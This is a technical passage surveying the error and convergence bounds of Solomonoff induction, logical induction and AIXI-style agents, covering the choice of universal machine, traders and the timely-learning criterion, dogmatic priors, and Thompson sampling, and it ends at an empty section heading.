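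To avoid this, they define a complexity that can only decrease as the data grow. The program may read some of the past, but it has to output the same μ however the past continues. This lets them replace K(l) with a term that depends on how typical the past is of μ and stays bounded for data that are random in the technical sense. Suppose the environment repeats a block of n zeros and a 1 forever. After the first block, a program can read n off the data, so the bound on future errors drops from K(n) to about K(K(n)). For a typical n near a million, that is a drop from roughly 29 bits to 9.

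The new complexity also explains why waiting doesn't help in the halting example. Chernov and colleagues prove that a past of only zeros, however long, never lowers the complexity of anything by more than a fixed constant. After a billion zeros, the bound on future errors is therefore no better than it was at the start, because the observer has learned nothing about when p halts. In the picture example, she learns almost everything from one observation. An observer generally can't compute which of these situations she is in, since conditional complexity is uncomputable too.

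### When only some of the bits follow a pattern

All these bounds assume that the whole sequence comes from a computable distribution. Suppose instead that every bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, while the bits in odd positions follow no computable distribution. We would still want M to learn to predict the even bits. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that it does if we rescale M so that the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to one. Without the rescaling, the forecasts can fail to converge. Their theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but doesn't bound the total error, so the common description of Solomonoff induction was accurate for this problem.

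Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, bound the total squared error on the bits that a pattern fixes. If a program of k bits decides which sequences fit the pattern, this total is at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. The sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite, though it grows very slowly.

A much better bound holds for classification, where the sequence alternates between items and labels and only the labels matter. One example is sorting film files into colour and black-and-white. The rule may be short, but a realistic distribution over films would be enormously complex, so Solomonoff's original bound is of little use. For a rule of k bits that runs within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, however complex the films are. With k = 100, and ignoring constants, this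 is about 2 billion, compared with about 10^68 for a general pattern.

### The choice of machine and the distance from M

K(μ) depends on which universal machine we choose. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of machine can therefore make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

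The errors can also be large. Consider a machine that first checks whether its program begins with a million 1s. If so, it runs the rest of the program as an ordinary universal machine would. If not, it prints the program's own bits. This machine is universal because it can run any program placed after a million 1s. But nearly all random programs lack that opening, so the mixture puts almost all its weight on the hypothesis that the data are fair coin tosses. Given an endless run of zeros, the resulting predictor keeps the probability of a 1 near one half for about a million steps, until the hypothesis "all zeros" overtakes the coin tosses. Its total squared error is about 500,000, whereas a more ordinary machine's would be a small constant.

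Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He proposes putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the predictor works on one very long string and the choice among reasonable machines matters less. This seems right, but it depends on an informal idea of which machines are reasonable. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* describes formally identifying "natural" universal machines as the most important problem on its list, and probably the hardest.

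Another common answer is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, since different versions of M converge as data accumulates. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this answer conflicts with the usual reply to the objection that M is uncomputable. That reply is that we can use computable approximations, but these don't always converge, so someone who relies on them can't dismiss the choice of machine by appealing to convergence.

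The distance between the approximations and M is also unknown, because programs that are still running may change the forecast. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that an algorithm can likewise approach K from above by finding ever shorter programs, but with no guarantee of how fast it will converge. Some computable predictors do have loss bounds, but they compete with a narrower class of hypotheses. Using only the shortest program that fits the data, instead of the whole mixture, doesn't solve the problem either. That program is still uncomputable, and Chernov and colleagues report that the error bound becomes exponentially worse. A mistake may then eliminate only one hypothesis, whereas with the full mixture it eliminates about half of the remaining weight.

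Even a predictor known to be very close to the ideal one may not satisfy the same error bound. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose relative entropy from the universal mixture is at most η bits. The total squared error remains finite in every computable environment, but the bound rises from order K(μ) to order K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), and they prove that for infinitely many environments some such predictor has an error of this larger order. Their construction picks an opening string that is very improbable under the mixture but certain in one particular environment. After that string, it replaces the next N forecasts with fifty-fifty guesses. This adds little to the relative entropy because the mixture rarely produces the string, but in the chosen environment all N forecasts are bad. If K(μ) is 1,000 and η is a thousandth of a bit, N can be of the order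 of 10^298. Averaged over all environments according to their prior weights, the extra error is only of the order of η.

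## What logical induction promises on any given day

Solomonoff's bound is a theorem about one particular predictor, while most theorems about logical induction are about a criterion that infinitely many sequences of prices satisfy. LIA is one algorithm that meets this criterion. The criterion alone implies nothing about the prices on any particular day. LIA does have a bound resembling Solomonoff's, although it does not appear in the 2016 paper.

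### The criterion and a finite number of bad days

Write P_n(φ) for the price of the sentence φ on day n, and D_n for the finite set of sentences that the deductive process has output by then. On day i a trader buys s_i(φ) shares of each of finitely many sentences, where a negative number means selling. A *world* W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. In the world W, the trader's holdings and cash after day n are worth

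V_n(W) = Σ over i ≤ n, Σ over φ, of s_i(φ) · ( W(φ) − P_i(φ) ).

A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true. The trader exploits the prices if the set

{ V_n(W) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows how proofs affect these values. A trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Until the deductive process outputs "1+1=2", the trader is down $6.47 in a plausible world where that sentence is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. Afterwards, the trader is up 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false. The trader's holdings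 are the same, but the proof has ruled out the worlds in which the trader loses money.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least $5.

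The criterion concerns all days together, and changing finitely many of them makes no difference to it. An appendix to the paper covers this property, closure under finite perturbations. The proof is short if each day's prices form a finite list, as LIA's do, with every unlisted sentence at zero. Suppose two sequences of prices differ only on the first N days, and some trader exploits one of them. A second trader can exploit the other by doing nothing for N days and then copying the first trader's orders. Wherever the first trader's strategy refers to prices from the first N days, the second uses a stored copy of the prices the first one saw. Leaving out N days of trades changes the total value by at most a fixed amount, so the values still have a lower bound and no upper bound. Hence either both sequences are logical inductors or neither is. (The lists have to be finite for this argument.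 An infinite list of prices on day 1 could contain the answers to infinitely many hard questions, and traders could look them up for ever after.)

We could therefore take LIA, replace its prices for the first 10^100 days with $1 for "1+1=3" and zero for everything else, and still have a logical inductor. For any day and any finite list of prices, some logical inductor has exactly those prices on that day. So Rob was right about the criterion itself, and we can learn about a particular day only from how the algorithm works.

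### What "timely" learning means

The reasoner that puts 100 percent on both "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" until it can run the program still converges, because each of its prices eventually reaches the right value and stays there. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that convergence alone is easy to achieve. A reasoner can price every sentence at zero, search through all proofs, and raise a sentence's price to $1 when it finds a proof. They wanted prices that become reasonable before the proofs are found.

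Their theorem on timely learning is the headline result about believing provable sentences before the proofs appear. In symbols, if φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is a list of theorems that a program can write down quickly, then

∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀n > N: P_n(φ_n) > 1 − ε.

If the proof of φ_n appears on day f(n), then for every n above some threshold N, the inductor is nearly certain of φ_n at least f(n) − n days earlier, however fast f grows.

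For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. For each input n, we can prove "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program. These sentences are quick to write down, so as n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, even though the run would finish long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones that he can't yet check.

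A similar theorem covers mutually exclusive claims. If a program lists the pairs "prg(n)=0" and "prg(n)=1", then for any ε > 0, the sum of the two prices on day n eventually stays below 1 + ε.

The choice to check the nth sentence on the nth day is arbitrary. If we split a list of theorems into its odd and even entries, a program can still write each half quickly, so the inductor learns to believe two new sentences a day. The same argument works for n² sentences by day n, or any other polynomial number. Another theorem, on the persistence of knowledge, guarantees that for large n the price of φ_n stays close to $1 on all later days.

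"Timely" therefore means that belief comes before proof for large n, not that it comes soon. Garrabrant and colleagues say right after their definition that it doesn't limit how large N can be, and that convergence may take a very long time.

A logical inductor has prices for sentences about its own prices, such as "on day n the price of φ is above 70 cents". For a particular φ and n, whether it gets that sentence right on day n depends on what it has learned by then, so "Logical Induction" answers that "it's hard to say". The paper's proof that the errors vanish applies only to a whole sequence of such sentences.

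A logical inductor's calibration record can look bad again and again. A forecaster is well calibrated if about half of the sentences to which it gives 50 percent turn out to be true. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is assigned a very late digit of π. The sentences in a block are all true if its digit is even, and all false otherwise. If nobody can predict these digits, 50 percent is the right probability for each sentence. But each block contains about 90 percent of all the sentences so far, so after a block of a billion true sentences, the great majority of the sentences given 50 percent have been true, and after a later block of false ones, the great majority have been false. The calibration theorem guarantees only that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to values near one half, so on any given day it may be far from one half.

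LIA's runtime is underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, and the paper specifies neither order. Garrabrant and colleagues say that admitting only traders that run within a stricter time limit would produce "dumber" inductors with better runtimes. They expect a trade-off between the computing time an inductor uses each day and how fast its prices approach their limits, and they leave measuring it as an open problem. The only theorem in the paper's short section on runtime and convergence rates is that no computable function gives a waiting time for every provable sentence.

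### How LIA sets its prices

LIA begins with a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, trader k runs its program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If this produces a valid strategy, the trader follows it. Otherwise, it does nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.

LIA then makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b = 1, 2, 3, … and scales down any trade that could push a copy's losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. Suppose a copy with a budget of $1 is down 40 cents in one plausible world, and today's trade could lose another $1.20 there. LIA halves the trade so the copy can lose only the remaining 60 cents. A copy that has lost its whole budget in some plausible world stops trading permanently.

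Next, LIA combines all the copies into one large trader, which the paper calls a trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b). To keep the calculation finite, trader k takes no part before day k. (There are infinitely many budgets, but beyond a certain size they no longer restrict anything, so LIA can treat all the larger copies as one.)

Finally, LIA looks for prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Suppose each price is adjusted by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, then cutting the result off at 0 and 1. The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at a dollar and sells only shares priced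 at zero, so it can't make a profit. LIA tries one finite list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

A toy case has one sentence and two traders. At a price of p, trader 1 orders 0.8 − p shares and trader 2 orders 0.2 − p, so trader 1 buys below 80 cents and sells above it. Trader 1 has twice the weight of trader 2. Their combined order is zero when 2(0.8 − p) + (0.2 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. This price is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the traders' places on the list.

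Without continuity, there might be no suitable price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would then profit at every price. If the trader's orders have to change gradually with the price, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

The proof that LIA is a logical inductor is short. If some trader exploited the prices, the firm would too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader and its other members can lose only a limited amount. But the firm can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is at most a dollar, so no trader can exploit the prices.

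### Rob's objection: a waiting time for every trader

The proof of each property of logical inductors constructs a trader, or one for each tolerance ε, that would exploit any prices without the property. For the theorem on timely learning, the trader buys a share of φ_n when the price is below 1 − ε, waits for the proof, and repeats. The criterion implies that this trader's profits are bounded, so it eventually stops finding prices that low, but the criterion gives no bound on when that happens.

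The guarantees are pointwise, as Rob argued, because the proof of each property uses its own trader. To conclude that many properties hold on the same day, we would need to know how fast the inductor closes each opportunity for profit, which the definition of exploitation doesn't specify. LIA's construction shows this gap, because only finitely many traders have joined the firm by day n.

He illustrated this by imagining that LIA's list of traders stopped at number 3↑↑↑3, which is Knuth's notation for a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The shortened algorithm may no longer satisfy the criterion, so none of the theorems apply to it. But trader k does nothing before day k, so the shortened and full versions announce the same prices up to day 3↑↑↑3, and nobody will ever see their outputs differ.

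Kosoy replied that if LIA stopped at trader N, the first N traders still couldn't exploit its prices. Rob answered that only finitely many of the infinitely many properties the theorems provide would remain, and that someone would have to work out which. Kosoy didn't think the loss was disproportionate, because a theorem's conclusion for a given list of sentences and a given tolerance still holds if the one trader it needs is among the first N. Both of them seem to be right. The example does show that we can't learn about early prices from the criterion, because we can break the criterion without changing any of those prices. After the cut, we still have facts about individual traders near the start of the list.

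Another participant in the thread, who used logical induction in their own research, accepted that the criterion is pointwise but thought this was about as much as one could ask. A single trader can simultaneously look for inconsistencies in a set of sentences that grows polynomially with the day number, follow many strategies for finding proofs, and test a growing set of statistical patterns. Once that trader can no longer exploit the market, the market does well in all these respects together.

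This answers more of Rob's objection than it may seem to, because one trader can cover an infinite list of pairs of exclusive claims. Suppose that on day n the trader examines the first n² pairs and sells both claims in every overpriced pair, in proportion to the excess. If the deductive process has already output that each of these pairs is exclusive, the trader profits from all the overpriced pairs at once. Its profits are bounded, so the largest excess among the first n² pairs must go to zero as n grows. For any ε > 0, there is therefore a single day after which no examined pair is overpriced by more than ε.

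This reply works only if one program generates the whole collection. No single waiting time works for every trader, because a trader's program can have any number of hard-to-compute facts written into it. The commenter concluded that Rob's standard was too strict, while Rob counted it as a failure of the framework that the most obvious strengthening is impossible. Either way, the length of the wait remains unknown.

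### A bound on what each trader can win

The commenter suggested asking for a different kind of uniformity, a simple function that bounds how much each trader can multiply its wealth, and noted that LIA already has one. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this bound, because they only need the winnings to be finite to prove the criterion, but it follows from two steps in their proof.

Let G be the amount that the copy of trader k with budget b has won by some day, in some world that is plausible on that day. Its share of the firm's winnings is 2^(−k−b) · G. The other members can lose at most their budgets. Multiplied by their weights and added up, these losses come to less than

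Σ over k', b' of 2^(−k'−b') · b' = 2.

The firm as a whole never gains more than 1. So 2^(−k−b) · G − 2 is at most 1, and therefore

G ≤ 3 · 2^(k+b).

For the copy of trader 20 with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 · 2^21, or about $6.3 million. It holds for as long as LIA runs and in every plausible world, so it also covers paper winnings from unsettled shares.

Kosoy gave a similar inequality in the thread for her own forecaster, which predicts observations instead of pricing sentences and has "gamblers" in place of traders. Let ξ(j) be the weight of gambler j and ζ(c) the weight of budget c, where each set of weights adds up to one. If the worst plausible value of gambler k's holdings has stayed above −b up to some time, then the best plausible value up to that time is at most

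( Σ over j, c of ξ(j) · ζ(c) · c ) / ( ξ(k) · Σ over c > b of ζ(c) ).

The top line is the average budget. The bottom line is the total weight of the copies of gambler k with budgets above b. These copies all place the same bets because their budgets never restrict them. With LIA's weights, 2^(−j) and 2^(−c), the bound is 2 · 2^(k+b), or about $4.2 million for k = 20 and b = 1. LIA's bound has a 3 instead of a 2 because LIA allows the firm to make small daily gains. Kosoy said that her inequality is something like a limit on the number of mistakes, as in the standard guarantees of online learning, and not a limit on the time until convergence.

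How useful these bounds are depends on k. If LIA lists programs in order of length, with the time limit counted as part of the program, about 2^L programs are shorter than L bits, so k is at least about 2^L for a trader of L bits. Number 20 is a program of four bits, too short to do anything interesting. For a trader of 100 bits, k is at least 10^30. That trader does nothing before day 10^30, and the bound on its winnings has more than 10^29 digits.

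Solomonoff's mixture gives a hypothesis of L bits a weight of about 2^(−L). With this numbering, LIA gives a trader of L bits a weight of about 2^(−2^L). Kosoy suggested weighting traders by 2^(−L) instead, on the grounds that simpler patterns are usually more important. Nothing in the proof depends on the original weights, as long as they are positive and add up to at most one, so the bound would become

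G ≤ 3 · 2^(L+b).

For a trader of 100 bits and a budget of $1, this is about 8 × 10^30, which is still enormous, but its logarithm is now proportional to the length of the program. For the trader to enter the market sooner, LIA would also have to admit all traders of up to n bits on day n. It would then handle about 2^n traders that day, which is possible in principle because the construction only requires the number to be finite. Kosoy didn't know whether different universal machines would lead to similar inductors under such a scheme. Unlike in Solomonoff induction, translating a program from one machine to another also affects whether a trader meets its time limit.

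### From winnings to mistakes

A bound on winnings limits an inductor's mistakes only if each mistake lets some trader win something. The strength of that limit depends on when the bets are settled. The calculations below apply LIA's bound to three cases that the paper doesn't work out.

The most favourable case is that of exclusive claims. Suppose that by day n the deductive process has established that the claims in the nth pair can't both be true, but not which of them is true, if either. Let x_n be the amount by which the sum of their prices exceeds 1 (or zero if it doesn't). A trader sells x_n shares of each claim. It takes in x_n · (1 + x_n) dollars and will owe at most x_n, so it gains at least x_n² dollars immediately, in every plausible world. If this is trader k, LIA's bound for a budget of $1 gives

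Σ x_n² ≤ 3 · 2^(k+1), summing over all n ≥ k.

This is a total error bound of the same kind as Solomonoff's. In this case we can do even better. The trade carries no risk, so the trader can sell 2^n times as many shares on day n without ever running into its budget. (Writing down the number 2^n takes only about n digits, so the trader still runs in polynomial time.) It then gains at least 2^n · x_n² on day n, and this single gain has to stay within the bound, which means that

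x_n ≤ √3 · 2^((k+1−n)/2) for every n ≥ k.

This is a computable convergence rate. Twenty days after the trader joins the firm, the two prices add up to less than 1.003. After that day, LIA can't put 100 percent on both claims, even if the program takes a billion years to run. Almost all of the wait is k, the time before the trader joins. If LIA weighted and admitted traders by length, a 1,000-bit trader would bring the sum below 1.003 by day 1,020, but LIA would have to handle about 2^1,020 traders that day.

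The rate depends on the deductive process having already established that the claims are exclusive, so that the mispricing contradicts its output. For theorems the process has not yet proved, the bound is much less informative. Suppose trader 20 has a budget of $1 and buys one share of φ_n whenever the price is below 90 cents, then waits for the proof before buying again. It earns at least 10 cents each time, so the limit of $6.3 million allows about 63 million purchases. (The gradual orders that continuity requires would change these numbers slightly.)

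A trader that reinvests does better. If it starts with its dollar when it joins the firm and stakes half of its wealth each time, its wealth grows by at least 5 percent with each purchase that pays off. After about 320 such purchases, it would pass $6.3 million. The number of purchases needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the bound, in proportion to k. Solomonoff's total is likewise proportional to K(μ) rather than 2^K(μ).

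The inductor can make more mistakes than the trader makes purchases, because it can underprice a new theorem every day while the trader's money is tied up waiting for a proof. If each proof arrives within d days, the inductor underprices theorems on at most about 320 · d days after the trader joins. If the waits keep growing, k and ε alone no longer limit the number of such days. Suppose the proof of φ_n appears on day 2^n. The trader buys its first share on day 20 and gets its money back on day 1,048,576. It buys again, and the next payment comes on a day whose number has more than 300,000 digits. Every price between those two payments could be wrong, and the trader would earn nothing from it in that time.

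Spreading the money over more purchases doesn't avoid the problem, because the trader's unsettled stakes can't add up to more than its wealth. With that many open bets, most would have to be tiny, and so would the profit from correcting each mistake. If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, the deductive process may never release the stake, unless the trader holds a combination of shares like the ten of φ and ten of ψ.

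In Solomonoff induction, the next bit settles each forecast, so a hypothesis that forecasts better than M gains weight immediately. A logical inductor is most useful for sentences that are far ahead of the proofs, but bets on those sentences take the longest to settle. The theorem on timely learning still applies to them. The trader can make only about 320 successful purchases, so at some point after the last one, the price of each new theorem stays at 90 cents or more. But when proofs arrive on day 2^n, the bound allows the 320th purchase to come as late as a day whose number is a tower of 319 twos with a 20 on top.

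## Why the guarantees weaken when the reasoner must act

Solomonoff's predictor observes the next bit regardless of its forecast, and a logical inductor receives the same proofs regardless of its prices. An agent like AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes. It can therefore predict everything it observes and still never find out that another action would have earned more reward. It can also fall into a trap and permanently lose the chance to do better.

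### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with a door on the left and a door on the right. On each step it can wait, which earns 0.6 points, or go through a door. Each door leads to a room with no way out. One room gives 1 point on every step, and the other gives nothing. The agent doesn't know which room is the trap and gives the two possibilities equal weight. Later rewards count for less, and we scale values so that 1 point on every step has value 1.

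Going through either door has an expected value of 0.5, while waiting forever has a value of 0.6. An agent that maximizes expected reward under this mixture therefore waits forever. Its predictions are perfect, because it expects 0.6 points on every step and gets them. But one of the doors would have given it a value of 1, so it falls short by 0.4 at every step, and it learns nothing by waiting.

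AIXI also generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it does learn to predict the rewards of its own behaviour and, like Solomonoff's predictor, makes only a small total number of errors.

Now suppose the agent thinks it 70 percent likely that the trap is on the right. Going left is then worth 0.7, so the agent goes left. If the trap is in fact on the left, the agent never earns another point, although it has made only one bad prediction and will never make another. Its regret grows by a point on every step, but it loses nothing compared with the best it can still do from inside the trap, which is the only comparison most of the theorems below make.

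### When a mixture agent learns to act well

In some classes of environments, neither problem arises. A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class if its average reward approaches the best achievable average in every environment in that class. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, a mixture agent is too.

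Let V_ν be the mixture agent's expected total reward over m steps in environment ν, V*_ν the best achievable total, and U_ν the total that some other policy earns. If μ is the true environment, then

w_μ · (V*_μ − V_μ) ≤ Σ w_ν · (V*_ν − V_ν) ≤ Σ w_ν · (V*_ν − U_ν), summing over all ν in the class.

The first inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative. The second holds because the mixture agent, by definition, maximizes the weighted total Σ w_ν V_ν. If the other policy loses at most Δ(m) points in every environment, the last sum is at most Δ(m), and so

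V*_μ − V_μ ≤ Δ(m) / w_μ.

A rate for any one policy therefore gives a rate for the mixture agent. But a small prior weight w loosens the bound far more here than in prediction, because the bound contains 1/w instead of ln(1/w). For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, 1/w is about 10^301, while ln(1/w) is about 693.

Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Hutter calls one ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which excludes traps. A simple policy for m steps is to act at random for about the first m^(2/3) steps, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best plan under those estimates. The random phase loses about m^(−1/3) points per step on average, and errors in the estimates lose about as much again. With a million steps,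 the random phase lasts 10,000 steps and the average loss is about 0.01 times a constant.

The constant depends on the environment. A finite class has a largest constant, so the mixture agent's average loss also shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3). In an infinite class there may be no largest constant, and Hutter proves only that the loss goes to zero. He left bounds for finite times to future work.

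With discounting, the theorem for these processes also requires a horizon that grows without limit, so that the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages. The usual geometric discounting, which gives each reward a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, doesn't satisfy this condition.

The theorem does not apply to the hallway either, because no policy is self-optimizing there. An agent that waits forever loses 0.4 points per step, and one that always picks the same door walks into the trap in one of the two cases. An agent that tosses a coin to choose the door has an even chance of walking into the trap in either case.

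### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask for less. They compare an agent with the best it can still do after the history it has actually produced. Let e_n be the gap between the two values at step n. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

e_n → 0,

and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if

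(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / n → 0.

The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they take up a vanishing fraction of the time. Under both versions, an agent in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable when learning in environments that don't allow recovery.

In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. As Lattimore and Hutter describe his argument, AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, and no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can meet even this weak condition.

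No deterministic agent can meet the strong condition, at least if its discount function is computable. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment with two actions, "up", which gives a reward of half a point, and "down", which gives nothing. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing "down" three times in a row, because each such run loses it more than 0.1 in value. Let T be the last step at which it presses "down" three times in a row. Now consider a second environment that is the same until after step T, when three "downs" in a row make every further "down" give a full point. The agent never presses "down" three times in a row after T, so it gets the same rewards in both environments. In the second, its value stays at or below 0.5 when it could be about 0.73.

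An agent that randomizes its actions can escape this argument because it need not have a fixed step after which it is certain to have stopped exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent with a bounded horizon whose error goes to zero with probability one. The probability that it explores depends on how much it could learn, and goes to zero over time. A tiny chance of exploring barely lowers expected reward, but over infinitely many steps the agent can still learn what it needs.

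Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets the weak condition with geometric discounting in every deterministic computable environment. It keeps a fixed list of these environments and usually acts as though the first one that fits its history were true. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of about log n random actions. There are infinitely many bursts, and they get longer without limit, so they eventually cover any fixed horizon. With probability one, some burst will therefore include whatever sequence of actions the agent needs to discover a serious mistake in its model.

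This can take an extremely long time. Suppose a particular string of 20 actions unlocks one point per step forever and nothing else earns points, but the hypothesis that nothing ever earns points comes before the true one on the agent's list. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent falls short of the optimal value by about 0.12 until a burst of random actions contains the string. The expected number of such bursts reaches one only after more than 10^600 steps.

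Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no deterministic computable agent is weakly optimal in all these environments. A computable environment can run the agent's program and give a point only when the action taken differs from the program's output. For some discount functions, even uncomputable agents fail. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), an agent of age n places half of its remaining weight beyond step 2n. To rule out a better long-term plan, it would have to keep exploring for periods as long as its current age, which would take up too much of its time.

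### A prior that punishes exploration

Orseau's result leaves open whether AIXI could do well with a good prior, or at least on simpler problems. Leike and Hutter show that not all universal priors guarantee good performance, even on simpler problems. Their *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI stick to almost any computable policy.

To build it, pick a policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

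ξ' = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. With ε = 0.01, ν has 100 times the weight of ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so no evidence can change that ratio. The agent therefore remains 99 percent sure that any deviation leads to permanent punishment, so it values a deviation at less than 0.01. As long as it values following π at more than 0.01, it never tries anything else.

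Suppose the task is to predict a sequence for one point per correct bit, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns a third of a point per step, less than it would by tossing a coin. On a row of levers, it can spend for ever on a bad one that pays just enough. (An agent that cares only about the next reward is immune, since later punishment means nothing to it. Ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon are another exception, because Hutter's theorem applies there.)

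Changing the machine in Solomonoff induction raises the error bound by a constant, but even a small change can do serious damage to AIXI. For ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits on the machine behind the dogmatic prior. Switching to that machine raises the bound on Solomonoff's total squared error by about 5, but it can stop AIXI from ever exploring. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the construction to classes that don't contain the mixture itself.

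Leike and Hutter's results also undermine two other ways of calling AIXI optimal. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, in the class of all computable environments. Suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the agent a point per step forever if it makes A's choice and nothing if it makes B's. B does worse than A there, so it doesn't do at least as well as A in every environment.

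The other way is to average over environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This average is the Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence. But the weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter find that, for any version of the score, an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also find versions on which a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the machine.

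### Thompson sampling

The trouble comes from too little exploration, so the obvious repair is to add more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives this as the remedy for dogmatic priors, with Thompson sampling as its example. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random, giving each environment a probability equal to its current weight in the mixture. It acts as though the chosen environment were real for long enough to cover most of the discounted reward, then picks again.

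Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that its expected error goes to zero in every environment of a countable class that the mixture covers. The agent has a real chance of picking any environment that keeps a substantial weight, so it keeps trying the best policy for that environment. If the environment's predictions about that policy were wrong, its weight would fall. In the long run, the agent therefore mostly picks environments that correctly predict the results of both their own best policy and the true environment's best policy, so the policy it follows must be nearly as good as the true best one.

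The dogmatic prior can't stop the Thompson sampling agent permanently, because the agent still picks other environments a fixed fraction of the time while the weights stay the same. But convergence in mean is weaker than strong optimality. Leike and his coauthors give an example in which an agent can take half a point per step or try a detour that may have opened since it last looked. Thompson sampling tries the detour infinitely often, though more and more rarely. After the first useless step of each attempt, the agent is already committed to a second, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it loses 0.045 in value every time, however late the attempt comes.

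An agent that explores can also lose a lot of reward early on. Suppose there are 1,001 levers. The first gives 0.99 points, one of the others gives 1 point, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent that gives the possibilities equal weight always pulls the first lever, and over 1,000 pulls it loses 10 points compared with pulling the best one. Thompson sampling tries the others one after another and loses about 500 points, even if it pulls each wrong lever only once. It would then need about 50,000 pulls to overtake the Bayesian agent, which keeps losing 0.01 points per pull.

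Leike and his coauthors also derive sublinear regret, under a recoverability assumption. Let V*_t be the best value that an agent can still achieve from step t onward. The assumption is that

sup over π of | E_opt[V*_t] − E_π[V*_t] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where E_opt is the expectation after t − 1 steps of optimal play and E_π the expectation after t − 1 steps of policy π. In words, even an agent that has played as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and lose almost nothing from then on. This fails in the hallway, where one agent may be in the good room and the other in the trap.

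The assumption is stricter than it looks with geometric discounting. An agent that needs ten steps to recover from a mistake loses as much value when it is old as when it is young, so the loss doesn't go to zero. If the horizon grows with age, those ten steps matter less and less. The regret theorem therefore works best with a discount function whose horizon grows, but more slowly than the agent's age.

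Neither the theorem on expected error nor the one on regret gives a convergence rate. Leike and his coauthors attribute this to their weak assumptions about the environment, and they think finite guarantees are probably impossible without further assumptions.

### How many bad steps, and for how many environments

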